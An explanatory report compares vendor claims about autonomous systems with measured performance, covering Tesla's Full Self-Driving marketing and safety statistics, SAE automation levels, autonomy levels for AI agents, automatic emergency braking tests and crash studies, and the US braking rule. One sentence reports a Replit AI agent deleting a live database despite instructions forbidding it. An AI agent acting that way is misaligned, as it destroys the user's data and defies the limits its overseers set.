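# Gaps between what vendors claim for autonomous systems and what the systems do

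## What do vendors claim, and what counts as a gap?

Automatic brakes, driver-assistance systems, robotaxis and AI agents do some of the work that a person would otherwise do, and the companies that sell them have to tell buyers how much. A capability claim is any statement, name, image or figure that a vendor uses to do this. Researchers, crash investigators and regulators have compared many of these claims with what the systems do on roads, in hospitals and in offices. Some claims held up, but others failed, for reasons that varied widely.

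Tesla's marketing of Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance system for highways and city streets, is one example. In 2021 and 2022, the company described on its website a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla also published a disclaimer that the features it had enabled so far "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". The California Department of Motor Vehicles quoted both passages in *In the Matter of the Accusation Against Tesla Inc* (2022) and argued that the disclaimer contradicted the claim and did not cure it.

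The two statements can both be true, since one describes a design goal and the other describes the present. But few people read a car website closely enough to notice the difference, and Tesla's site also told buyers that they would only need to get in and tell the car "where to go".

Tesla has since added "(Supervised)" to the product's US name, but the contrast remains. In July 2026 the company posted a video of Lois, a 93-year-old in San Diego who uses FSD to visit family and run errands and is glad not to "have to wait for someone". Osmonbekov (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* that Tesla still requires the driver to monitor the road, and that a driver with slow reactions or failing sight may struggle to do this.

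### Levels of automation

The usual scale for driving automation comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from a professional body of vehicle engineers. The scale divides the work between person and machine as follows.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching the road and reacting | Taking over when something goes wrong | Conditions |
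|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver does one, system the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | System | System | A person, when the system asks | Limited |
| 4 | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical human could drive |

For a buyer, the most important distinction is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 system steers and controls speed, but it cannot recognise some events, so the driver has to watch the road the whole time and stays responsible. Carmakers and regulators usually call this driver assistance, although SAE uses that name for Level 1. Autopilot, Tesla's older system for highways, and FSD are both Level 2. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) still classed FSD that way in August 2026.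 From Level 3 upwards, the system does the whole driving task, at least under stated conditions, and this is called automated driving.

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes the car by itself when it detects an imminent collision. SAE International leaves it off the scale because it acts only for a moment, so the driver's job stays the same. A robotaxi is a car for hire driven by an automated driving system, normally a Level 4 one.

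SAE International explicitly warns against reading a level as a grade. Manufacturers assign the level themselves, based on what they designed the feature to do, and no set of tests could conclusively verify the assignment. A car designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 during road trials with a safety driver on board, even if it drives badly. "Level 4" is therefore itself a capability claim. A buyer can learn from it who is supposed to do what, but someone still has to find out how well the car drives.

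A level also means little unless we know the roads, speeds, weather and light for which the maker designed the system. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. Driverless airport shuttles have run at Level 4 for decades, on fixed courses behind physical barriers. A Level 3 car in mixed traffic and rain has a much harder job, despite the lower number. Tesla's robotaxis fall somewhere in between. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that they served six US metropolitan areas in October 2026, mostly small parts of each, at low speeds and largely off the highways. In Miami the zone covered mostly West Miami and a strip toward two neighbouring suburbs. In the San Francisco Bay Area the cars still carried safety drivers.

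AI agents now have their own autonomy scale. An AI agent is software built on a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a company database, to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels, each named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. They range from Level 1, where the user directs the work and the agent helps on demand, to Level 5, where the agent runs by itself and the user can only watch. Other researchers have adopted the scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), for example, uses it and cites the driving levels as a precedent.

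Here too the level is a design choice, separate from the agent's ability, so even a strong agent may have to ask permission before every step. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) used public documents to place 30 widely used products on the scale, without testing them. They placed agents that operate a web browser at Levels 4 and 5. Some chat products ranged from Level 1 for plain conversation to Level 3 or above for long research jobs, so a user may not notice when a request has turned into unsupervised action. An agent's operating conditions are the kinds of task, tools and data its developer built it for, and vendors rarely define them as clearly as a robotaxi company maps its service area.

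### Five kinds of claim

Most capability claims fall into one of five kinds.

- A product name: "Full Self-Driving", which Tesla changed to "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany called it misleading, as Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reported.
- A promise about the future: in May 2021, Fortune (2021) reported, Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk expected the company's cars to drive themselves more safely than humans within the year.
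- A safety statistic: Tesla executives have cited company figures as proof that FSD is up to 10 times safer than human drivers.
- A benchmark score, meaning a result on a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule: the developers of nine of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index publish scores for coding or for operating a computer.
- A statement that no human is needed: "no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

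Different kinds of claims need different checks. An outsider can at least try to reproduce a statistic or a score, but the only way to test a name is to find out what people take it to mean. SAE International advises against the term "self-driving", for example, because some people use it when no driver is present, others when nobody in the car is driving, and others when a system does any part of the driving.

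### What counts as a gap

A gap is a difference between what a claim leads a reasonable buyer to expect and what people observe when the system is in use.

The idea of the reasonable buyer comes from advertising law. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, asks whether an advertisement is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, and it judges by the "net impression" of the whole, as FTC (2016) restated. The FCC, the US communications regulator, has added that accurate text may not correct a misleading headline, since reasonable people may glance only at the headline. Under that approach, a disclaimer does little to settle whether a claim is misleading. The California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) reports that the state's regulators eventually ruled Tesla's wording misleading. But a gap exists whenever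 an expectation and an observation differ, even if it is lawful and nobody intended it.

The simplest cause of a gap is a claim that was false when the vendor made it. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reports that Tesla told the DMV in a November 2020 letter that its FSD test software could not recognise or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones or bad weather, among other things. In December Tesla added that the system would remain at Level 2 even after full release. If the website's "no action required" described the cars on sale in 2021, it was false by Tesla's own account.

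Other claims hold only under test conditions. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns hospital staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. It is a prediction tool, not an agent, but the mechanism is the same. Its developer reported accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means the model perfectly separates patients with and without sepsis. Outside researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and measured 0.63. At a threshold that hospitals might use for alerts, it missed two thirds of the septic patients. Lobentanzer attributes the difference partly to how the developer chose to run its evaluation, since such choices can raise a model's score even when nobody falsifies the results.

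Correct numbers can still mislead when the comparison is unfair. A count of crashes or failures is useful only when divided by exposure, meaning the miles driven or, for an agent, the tasks attempted. Osmonbekov reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in 800,000 miles, or one about every 57,000 miles, which is roughly eight times the average rate that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) records for American drivers. With only 14 crashes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one every 34,000 miles to one every 105,000. Both sides of the comparison also have to count the same kind of crash on the same kind of road. If a robotaxi company logs scrapes that ordinary drivers never report, its cars will look worse than they are. Mismatches can also favour the vendor. Tesla's "10 times safer" claim compared crashes that fired an airbag in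 its own cars with a national count of crashes that needed a tow truck. Digital Today reported that the figure fell to about three times when a researcher used airbag crashes for both.

Exposure matters just as much for reports of failure. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recall in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it. The incident proves that this can happen, but nobody can work out how often it happens without knowing how many jobs the agent had done.

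Averages can also hide inconsistency. Suppose two agents each score 80% on the same ten-task benchmark, averaged over repeated attempts. The first always completes the same eight tasks and always fails the other two, while the second has an 80% chance of completing any task. A business can give the first agent its eight tasks and keep the other two for people, but the second agent will complete a given task five times in a row only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A buyer who reads "80%" will probably picture something like the first agent. In tests of 15 actual models, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability.

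Finally, a vendor may not mention the human help its system needs. Musk has long said that Tesla's software needs none of the laborious local mapping that rival robotaxi companies do. In a Reuters investigation that Carrier Management (2026) republished, Tesla staff described labour-intensive safeguards, including local mapping, and said the company could not possibly extend them widely. The passenger's ride may be just as good with this help, but there is less reason to expect the service to spread quickly to other cities, or to cars people already own. Hidden help can even change a system's level of automation. By SAE's definitions, a feature that sometimes relies on a remote person to take over is at Level 3, even if its maker claims a higher level.

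### Disclosed limits, failed forecasts and gaps the other way

A failure is not a gap if it falls beyond a limit that the vendor stated where buyers would see it, because nobody was led to expect more. A robotaxi that refuses a trip outside its published zone, for example, is behaving as advertised. Deciding who has to know about the limit is harder. Tesla disclosed FSD's blind spots frankly, but in letters to a regulator, which don't correct what a buyer has picked up from the product's name. The same failure can therefore be a known limit under one description and a gap under another. A buyer should expect "a Level 2 system" to miss some hazards, but might well not expect that of "Full Self-Driving."

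Forecasts also need separate treatment. A missed date is evidence about how far to trust the forecaster, not a gap in this sense, because nobody can observe a future ability in use. There is plenty of such evidence about Tesla. Musk has been selling customers the idea of a car that drives itself unsupervised since 2016, and Lambert reports that the company now expects it in the second quarter of 2027, at first only for owners who add their cars to the robotaxi fleet. The distinction is less clear when a company charges for the promised ability in advance, as Tesla did with its $10,000 FSD option in 2021, or when it has reason to know better. Musk's forecast for 2021 is hard to reconcile with what Tesla had told the DMV a few months earlier.

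Gaps also occur when systems do better than people expect. In one trial that Lobentanzer reviews, programmers using the coding assistant GitHub Copilot finished a small, self-contained job 56% faster but estimated the gain at about 35%. More often, a system improves after a critical test and people keep repeating the criticism. Tesla's list of things FSD could not recognise comes from a 2020 letter. TechSpot reported that by August 2026 some owners were using FSD for 95% of their trips. The letter is probably out of date on what the software can do but still correct about who is responsible for the car.

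## Does automatic emergency braking stop the car when it should?

Almost every new car sold in the United States now has automatic emergency braking (AEB), and its performance is easy to test. An engineer can drive at a dummy car without touching the brake pedal and measure what happens. Researchers can also compare the crash records of millions of cars with and without the feature. AEB has failed many track tests, yet cars that have it run into the back of other vehicles about half as often as cars without it.

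### How the brakes come on

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) detects objects ahead with cameras, often together with radar. A computer estimates the time to collision, which is the distance to an object divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. At 30 mph a car covers 44 feet a second, so a stopped vehicle 88 feet ahead is two seconds away.

As that time runs down, the system first warns the driver with a light or a sound. If the driver does nothing, it applies the brakes, in some designs gently at first and then fully. If the driver brakes too weakly, many systems add braking force.

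Carmakers time the warning and the braking differently. AAA, the US federation of motoring clubs, measured four 2022 models for *Automatic Emergency Braking Performance in the Context of Common Crash Scenarios*. At 30 mph, the Chevrolet Equinox warned its driver 2.9 seconds before impact but began braking only 0.9 seconds before, 38 feet from the target, and then braked hard. The Toyota RAV4 began braking at 53 feet and slowed more gently. Braking late gives the driver more time to act first and makes unnecessary braking less likely. But it leaves little room to stop, and a car needs much more room as speed rises.

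The distance a car needs to stop is v²/2a, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. Since the speed is squared, doubling it quadruples the distance. The Equinox slowed at an average of 0.77 g in the 30 mph runs, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object. At that rate, the formula gives these figures for a stationary obstacle:

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Latest time to collision at which braking can begin |
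|---|---|---|
| 30 mph | 39 feet | 0.9 seconds |
| 40 mph | 69 feet | 1.2 seconds |
| 55 mph | 131 feet | 1.6 seconds |
| 62 mph | 166 feet | 1.8 seconds |

At 30 mph, the Equinox therefore began braking at almost exactly the last point where it could still stop in time. It stopped within about two feet of the target in four runs and hit it in the fifth. At 40 mph, it began braking 54 feet from the target, about 15 feet too late, and hit the target in all five runs, at an average of 22.5 mph.

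A car that brakes equally hard from 62 mph must start braking 166 feet from the obstacle. The obstacle looks smaller at that distance, and the driver still has almost two seconds to brake or steer around it. A system that acts this early will sometimes brake unnecessarily.

### Track tests with other cars

AAA ran its 2022 tests in easy conditions, on a dry, flat track in daylight. Dealers had serviced the cars and updated their software, and the testers cleaned the areas around the sensors every morning. They loaded each car to the weight that Euro NCAP, Europe's car-safety rating programme, prescribes for braking tests. They then drove each model towards a stationary dummy car five times at each speed.

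| 2022 model | Collisions avoided at 30 mph | Collisions avoided at 40 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet Equinox | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Ford Explorer | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Honda CR-V | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Toyota RAV4 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Total | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

The Explorer avoided a collision in every run at 30 mph, with seven feet to spare on average, but collided in every run at 40. A buyer who had seen only the 30 mph results would have had no warning of this. The CR-V and the RAV4, which started braking earliest at 30 mph, were also the only two that avoided any collisions at 40, as expected from the stopping-distance formula. Five runs are too few to rank those two.

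Most of the failures were partial. All four cars gave a warning and braked in all 40 runs. In the runs that ended in a collision, braking cut the speed by an average of 86% at 30 mph and 62% at 40 mph. The CR-V twice released its brakes about six and a half feet short of the target and rolled into it at around 3 mph.

AAA also drove the same cars towards a dummy car crossing their path at a right angle, to simulate a T-bone crash, and turned them left in front of an oncoming dummy car. In these tests, however, the cars hit the dummy in every run, and the systems did not reduce the severity of the impact.

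AAA chose these situations from US crash records for 2016 to 2020. Among crashes between two passenger vehicles that AEB might reasonably prevent or make less severe, rear-end crashes caused 36% of injuries, T-bone crashes 26% and left turns across oncoming traffic 17%. Rear-end crashes caused only 8% of deaths, while T-bone and head-on crashes caused 28% each. So AEB in 2022 worked best against the kind of crash that injures the most people but causes relatively few deaths. Of the rear-end deaths, 72% happened on roads with speed limits of 50 mph or more, well above the speeds at which these cars began to fail.

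Automatic emergency braking works better in newer cars. In *Out with the Old (Automatic Emergency Braking), In with the New*, AAA tested 2024 models against 2017 and 2018 versions of the same cars, back to back on the same day. At 12, 25 and 35 mph, the older cars avoided 51% of collisions and the 2024 cars avoided all of them. AAA then tested the 2024 cars at higher speeds. Three of the four avoided a collision at 45 mph, but none of those three did at 55 mph.

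Three out of four at 45 mph looks much better than 6 out of 20 at 40 mph two years earlier, but the tests used different models, which may explain some of the difference. The comparison of old and new versions is stronger evidence, and it suggests that people who judge AEB by a 2017 car will badly underrate a new one. The top speed at which AEB prevents a crash has risen by perhaps 10 or 15 mph, and cars still crash above it.

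### Pedestrians, by day and by night

Pedestrians are smaller than cars and can step out from behind things, and modest differences in speed greatly affect their risk of severe injury or death. According to AAA (2019), that risk is 18% for a pedestrian hit by a car at 20 mph and 47% at 30 mph.

That year AAA tested pedestrian braking on four 2019 sedans: a Chevrolet Malibu, a Honda Accord, a Tesla Model 3 and a Toyota Camry. In the easiest test, an adult dummy crossed in front of the car at 20 mph in daylight. The cars avoided the dummy in 40% of runs and slowed before impact in another 35%, by an average of 4.4 mph (Autoblog, 2019).

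AASHTO Journal's *AAA Says Pedestrian Detection Systems ‘Perform Inconsistently’* reports much worse results in the harder tests. At 20 mph, the cars hit a child darting out from between two parked cars 89% of the time, and two adults standing beside the road 80% of the time. Every car hit an adult crossing the road just after the car made a right turn. At 30 mph the systems were largely ineffective, and in the night test, at 25 mph, none of them reacted to the pedestrian.

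AAA repeated the night test in October 2025 with 2024 and 2025 versions of the same four models. *Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Evaluation* (2025) reports that the share of collisions avoided rose from zero to 60% in six years. The night test matters most because about three quarters of US pedestrian deaths happen after dark. The newer test covered only an adult walking straight across the road in front of a car doing 25 mph, so it doesn't show whether newer cars would do better in the child and right-turn tests.

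AAA also dressed the dummy in the reflective clothing that road workers and tow-truck crews wear. By day the cars avoided the dummy 95% of the time. At night the clothing helped some systems but made others fail to detect it at all. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, had already reported signs of the same problem in January, in *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025). The clothing that makes road workers obvious to human drivers may hide them from a car's sensors.

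### What crash records show

AEB performs much better against rear-end crashes on real roads than one might expect from the track tests. In an early IIHS study that AAA cites, cars with AEB had 50% fewer police-reported rear-end crashes than equivalent cars without it. The study covered six makes in 22 states from 2010 to 2015.

A far larger study had almost the same result. MITRE, a non-profit research company, ran it for a partnership of carmakers and the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. MITRE matched nine carmakers' equipment records for 98 million vehicles with police reports from 16 states. *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) estimates a 49% reduction in rear-end crashes (95% confidence interval: 48% to 50%). The reduction was 46% for 2015–2017 models and 52% for 2021–2023 models.

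Nobody had recorded how far each of these cars had driven, so MITRE estimated exposure from the number of cars that had been hit from behind. A car's own AEB should have little effect on whether it is hit from behind, so this number roughly tracks how much the group drives in traffic. Among cars without AEB, 467,649 had hit another vehicle from behind and 618,350 had been hit from behind, a ratio of 0.76. Among cars with AEB, the numbers were 115,248 and 364,432, a ratio of 0.32. The raw figures imply a 58% reduction, but after adjusting for differences such as the age of the car and the driver, MITRE arrived at 49%.

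Carmakers helped run this study, which is a reason for some caution, although the result agrees with the insurers' earlier one. Tesla did not take part, so the figure can't support a claim about its cars. MITRE knew only which cars had left the factory with AEB, so if some drivers had switched it off, the feature probably does better than 49% when it is on.

The benefit was smaller in the dark, in bad weather, on bends, for full-size pickups, and when the vehicle in front was a motorcycle, a bus or a large truck. Models that had failed NHTSA's braking tests prevented fewer crashes, so track results are some guide to performance on the road.

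The field evidence on pedestrians is weaker. IIHS puts the reduction in pedestrian crashes at 27%, but cautions that this figure does not apply to dark roads. MITRE found a reduction of only 9%, with an interval of 3% to 14%. Part of the difference may be that MITRE included cyclists and other road users whom some systems cannot detect, and excluded crashes without injuries. On either estimate, buyers should expect much less from pedestrian braking than from braking to prevent rear-end crashes.

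### How a feature can fail the test and still halve the crashes

The track tests and the crash records cover different conditions. AAA used a stationary dummy car, which is the hardest case at any given speed, but in traffic the vehicle ahead is often still moving. A car going 45 mph approaches one going 20 mph at a closing speed of only 25 mph. Braking at 0.77 g, it can match the slower car's speed before the gap shrinks by more than about 27 feet. MITRE found that AEB was less effective on roads with lower speed limits, the reverse of what the track tests might suggest, so the posted limit is evidently a poor guide to closing speed.

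The test drivers also had orders not to brake, whereas an ordinary driver who hears the warning usually does. In the 40 mph runs, the Equinox gave its warning 173 feet from the target. If a distracted driver took a second and a half to look up and hit the brakes, the car would travel 88 feet in that time, leaving 85 feet. It needs 69 feet to stop, so the Equinox, which crashed five times out of five in the test, would have stopped 16 feet short of the target. All the AEB-equipped cars in MITRE's study also had a collision warning, so the 49% reflects the combined effect of the warning and the automatic braking.

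Police reports miss many minor crashes, as MITRE acknowledges, so a system that reduces a 30 mph impact to a very slow one will often appear to have prevented the crash. For the people in the cars, such a slow impact is nearly as good as no crash. AAA counted a collision when the CR-V touched the dummy at 3 mph, but on a real street the two drivers would probably have looked at their bumpers and driven off without reporting it.

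The 49% applies only to rear-end crashes, so AEB's failures in crossing traffic do not lower it. Quoting it as the share of all crashes that AEB prevents greatly overstates the system's effect.

### Braking for nothing

A system can also fail by braking hard when there is nothing to hit. Drivers call this phantom braking, and the main danger is that the car behind may not stop in time.

Unwanted automatic braking has led to recalls and investigations. In October 2021 Tesla recalled about 11,700 cars after an update to its Full Self-Driving test software caused false collision warnings and unwanted emergency braking. In February 2022 NHTSA opened an investigation of about 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs after 278 complaints of braking with no obstacle ahead, and in 2024 it widened the inquiry to about three million vehicles. The 278 complaints amount to roughly one for every 6,000 cars.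 The true rate is surely higher, since most drivers who experience unwanted braking never report it to a regulator, but complaints alone are not enough to estimate how much higher.

The 49% figure may overstate how much AEB reduces crashes. MITRE measured exposure by counting cars that others had hit from behind, and phantom braking would raise that count. The distortion is probably small. If phantom braking made equipped cars 5% more likely to be hit from behind, the true reduction would be about 46%. But because the method uses these crashes as its baseline, it can't also count them as a harm.

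Engineers face a tradeoff because braking earlier prevents more crashes at high speed but causes more false braking. Track tests like AAA's don't measure false braking, because every run has a real obstacle in it. The evidence on AEB is weakest on false braking, and NHTSA was still asking carmakers and the public for data on it in November 2026, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*.

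### What carmakers promise

Carmakers mostly make modest claims about AEB. Fox News noted in its coverage of the 2019 pedestrian tests that no automaker claimed its system could prevent all accidents. The packages on AAA's 2022 cars had names such as "Honda Sensing", "Toyota Safety Sense" and "Pre-Collision Assist", which imply little more than help. In the MITRE study, the carmakers and NHTSA shared a definition of AEB as a system that brakes "to help avoid a collision or lessen the severity of impact".

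The 2022 cars braked in all 40 runs at a stopped car, so by that definition they did what their makers said. Someone who has never read the definition might expect "automatic emergency braking" to stop the car in time, which it did in 23 of the runs. It is harder to fault the makers for the failures in crossing traffic. MITRE still listed braking at intersections among the "newer and emerging" features in 2025, so most buyers had no specific promise of it.

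The widest gap was in pedestrian braking. Chevrolet called its 2019 system "Front Pedestrian Braking". Autoblog reported that all four makers warned in their owner's manuals that their systems might not work at night, and the tests showed that the warnings were accurate. But buyers see the name in the showroom and may never read the manual, so they may not learn of a limit that applies when most pedestrian deaths occur.

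Calling AEB "standard equipment" is also a capability claim, but a weak one. In 2016, 20 carmakers pledged to put AEB on at least 95% of their light vehicles. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported on 2 December that they have now met the last part of that pledge, which covers heavier pickups and vans. The braking requirement was low, since a system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that hit the target at 15 mph instead of 25 would pass. The same braking over the same distance would slow a car from 40 mph only to about 35 mph.

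Many current systems do far better than this. In 2024, IIHS replaced its old test with a harder one that adds higher speeds, a motorcycle and a semitrailer. Buyers still need a test result for a particular model to know how well it brakes, because they can learn very little from seeing AEB on the specification sheet.

### The US rule

In May 2024 NHTSA issued a much stricter safety standard, FMVSS 127, for new cars and light trucks up to 10,000 pounds. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), a car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds up to 62 mph and must detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The brakes must also come on automatically at up to 90 mph when a crash with a vehicle is imminent, and at up to 45 mph for a pedestrian, though at the highest speeds the car need not stop in time. NHTSA gave most carmakers until September 2029 to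 comply and estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent 24,000 injuries a year.

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' main US trade group, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule. In November 2024 the agency made small changes and kept the rest, including the deadline. The group's president, John Bozzella, called this "a disastrous decision" that would make cars more expensive and "endlessly – and unnecessarily – frustrate drivers" without doing much for safety. The Alliance challenged the rule in court in January 2025. The case has been on hold since that February while the new administration reviews the rule.

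On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline to September 2031. The proposal is open for public comment for 60 days, and the 2029 date remains in force until the agency makes the change final, although NHTSA's headline used the word "extends". NHTSA's reason was that 2025 models had trouble avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. Its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that the technology "has not progressed as much as expected".

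*Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a US lobbying group, called the proposal to postpone the technology "an unnecessary delay". The group found it especially odd that the same department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which also depend on automatic braking.

The independent tests support NHTSA's description of today's cars. None of AAA's 2024 models avoided a stopped car at 55 mph, let alone 62, and the 2025 models still hit the test pedestrian in 40% of the night runs. The tests are much weaker evidence about what carmakers could build by 2029. They show that the share of collisions avoided at up to 35 mph rose from about half to all in six or seven model years, and that the share of pedestrian collisions avoided at night rose from zero to 60% in six. The risk of false braking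 at high speed is a better argument for delay, and NHTSA is still collecting data on it.

Car buyers will also wait longer for official scores. NHTSA had planned to add pedestrian braking and tougher AEB tests to its five-star ratings for the 2026 model year, but delayed them to 2027 after carmakers complained that it had not published the pedestrian test procedures, according to Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025).

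## Do company crash statistics show that self-driving is safer than people?

Outsiders could measure the effect of automatic braking from police reports and factory equipment lists. Vendors hold most of the data on FSD and robotaxis. Carmakers must report certain crashes to NHTSA, but they don't have to report how far their systems drove, as Senator Markey's office (2026) complained in a letter to the agency. Outsiders can therefore count crashes but can seldom calculate a crash rate.

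The best-known figures come from the companies. Tesla executives have said that FSD is ten times safer than a human driver. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. On a fairer comparison, Tesla's figure falls to about two times safer, and the data can't show how much of that advantage comes from the software. Waymo's figure has held up much better.

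### How Tesla got to ten

For years Tesla published a quarterly comparison of crash rates for Teslas on Autopilot and US vehicles in general. In the third quarter of 2024, according to InsideEVs' *Tesla Just Released Autopilot Crash Data. We Have Doubts*, Teslas on Autopilot had one crash every 7.08 million miles and US vehicles had one every 670,000. The ratio between those figures is 10.6. A year later the figures were 6.36 million and 702,000, a ratio of about nine.

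Tesla's leaders applied the ratio to FSD. In July 2025 the finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, told investors that "a car on FSD being 10x safer" would drive sales. The board's chair, Robyn Denholm, repeated the claim at a shareholder meeting that November.

Tesla compared crashes in its own cars that set off an airbag with tow-away crashes nationwide, many of which are too mild to set one off. When Reuters examined the method in May 2026, Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid the comparison using airbag crashes for both groups, and two other researchers checked his calculation.

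In round numbers, Teslas using driver assistance went 7 million miles between airbag crashes, while the average US vehicle went 700,000 miles between tow-away crashes, a ratio of ten. Benedetti's corrected ratio of about three implies that only about three in ten vehicles in the national count had an airbag deploy. The average vehicle therefore went about 2.3 million miles between airbag crashes, about a third as far as the Teslas.

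Tesla defends its choice of a tow-away crash database on its website. It also considered a database of all police-reported crashes, about 72% of which damaged only property, and one of only fatal crashes. The tow-away database seemed the closest match to crashes that deploy an airbag. That is a reasonable basis for choosing the database, but it also records airbag deployments, so Tesla could have counted only those. Instead, Tesla counted every vehicle involved in a tow-away crash, which can include vehicles that drove away with a dented bumper.

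Some of Tesla's choices make its safety record look worse. It counts crashes regardless of fault, and its "major collisions" also include those in which no airbag deploys but another one-shot restraint, such as a seat-belt tensioner, does. These effects are probably small compared with a factor of three.

### "Seven times" and "85% fewer"

In November 2025, Tesla stopped mixing Autopilot miles with FSD miles. Mixing them had raised the score because drivers use Autopilot mainly on highways, where crashes are rare. But Tesla kept the tow-away comparison and claimed that FSD was seven times safer. At the shareholder meeting that month, Musk showed a chart with the words "85% less crashes".

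These are the same claim. A car that goes *r* times as far between crashes has 1/*r* as many crashes per mile, a reduction of 1 − 1/*r*. Going seven times as far is a reduction of 86%, or about 85%. Ten times as far is 90%, and three times is 67%. Percentages make the error look smaller than it was, because correcting the reduction from 90% to 67% means that more than three times as many crashes remain.

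If Benedetti's correction applies equally to the revised figure, that figure falls from seven to a little over two. By November 2026 Tesla's claim had risen again, to nine times fewer major collisions, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog by a critic of the company.

Tesla's claim of seven times fewer minor collisions adds almost no evidence beyond its claim about major ones. Tesla had no suitable national count of minor collisions, so it multiplied its national estimate for major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions among manually driven Teslas. In Tesla's own data that ratio is about three to one whether FSD is on or off, so the two claims were bound to come out about the same.

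### Comparing Teslas with Teslas

Tesla says the "most direct and statistically valid comparison" is between Teslas on FSD and Teslas that people drive themselves. This comparison avoids the tow-away problem because the same sensors record both groups. The fullest data are in *Article 39*, an evidence file for European regulators that Tesla put online in September 2026. It gives the following rates of major collisions in North America from January to October 2025. The manual column covers cars with automatic braking and other active safety features.

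| Type of road | FSD, per million miles | Manual, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.12 | 0.21 | 45% |
| Main through roads | 0.14 | 0.46 | 69% |
| Urban collector roads | 0.38 | 0.76 | 50% |
| Local access roads | 0.60 | 1.00 | 40% |

Altogether, FSD had 382 major collisions in 1.9 billion miles, or about one every 5 million miles. Manual driving had 12,668 in 25 billion miles, or about one every 2 million. The collision rate for manual driving was about 2.5 times as high, before adjusting for where people use FSD.

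Highways made up 63% of the FSD miles but 46% of the manual miles. If people had driven the same mix of roads as the FSD cars, at their own crash rates for each type of road, they would have had about 750 major collisions over the same distance. FSD had 382, so the ratio falls to about 2.0. With this many crashes, the range due to chance is roughly 1.8 to 2.2.

Phil Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, had already made a similar comparison using Tesla's earlier report. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, he divided 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD by 5 million for manually driven Teslas with active safety features, and got 1.8. He stressed that even this figure would be meaningful only if the underlying analysis were sound, and argued that it was not.

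The same file roughly indicates how much a car's age matters. Teslas average 4.1 years old and US vehicles 12.8, and newer cars of most makes have better crash-avoidance features. Tesla's oldest cars, which lack such features, had a major collision every 850,000 miles. Newer Teslas driven without FSD went 2.3 times as far between major collisions. This is a rough estimate of the effect of age, because the drivers of the two groups may also differ and the older cars had only 189 collisions. But comparing FSD with the average American car credits FSD with much of the benefit of a newer car.

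| Comparison | Times as far between crashes | Fewer crashes per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot and FSD against US vehicles, airbag against tow-away crashes | 10 | 90% |
| The same, airbag crashes on both sides | 3 | 67% |
| FSD alone against US vehicles, airbag against tow-away crashes | 7 | 86% |
| FSD against newer Teslas with a person driving | 2.5 | 61% |
| The same, matched for type of road | 2.0 | 49% |

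### The flaws nobody outside Tesla can measure

Halving serious crashes would still be a remarkable achievement, but it is unclear whether FSD caused the reduction. Drivers decide when to switch FSD on, and they tend to avoid driver assistance in complicated traffic where it feels unsafe. Matching by road type removes only part of this effect. Tesla acknowledges that its fleet-wide data do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvres. It describes the results as associations and warns against treating them as experimental findings.

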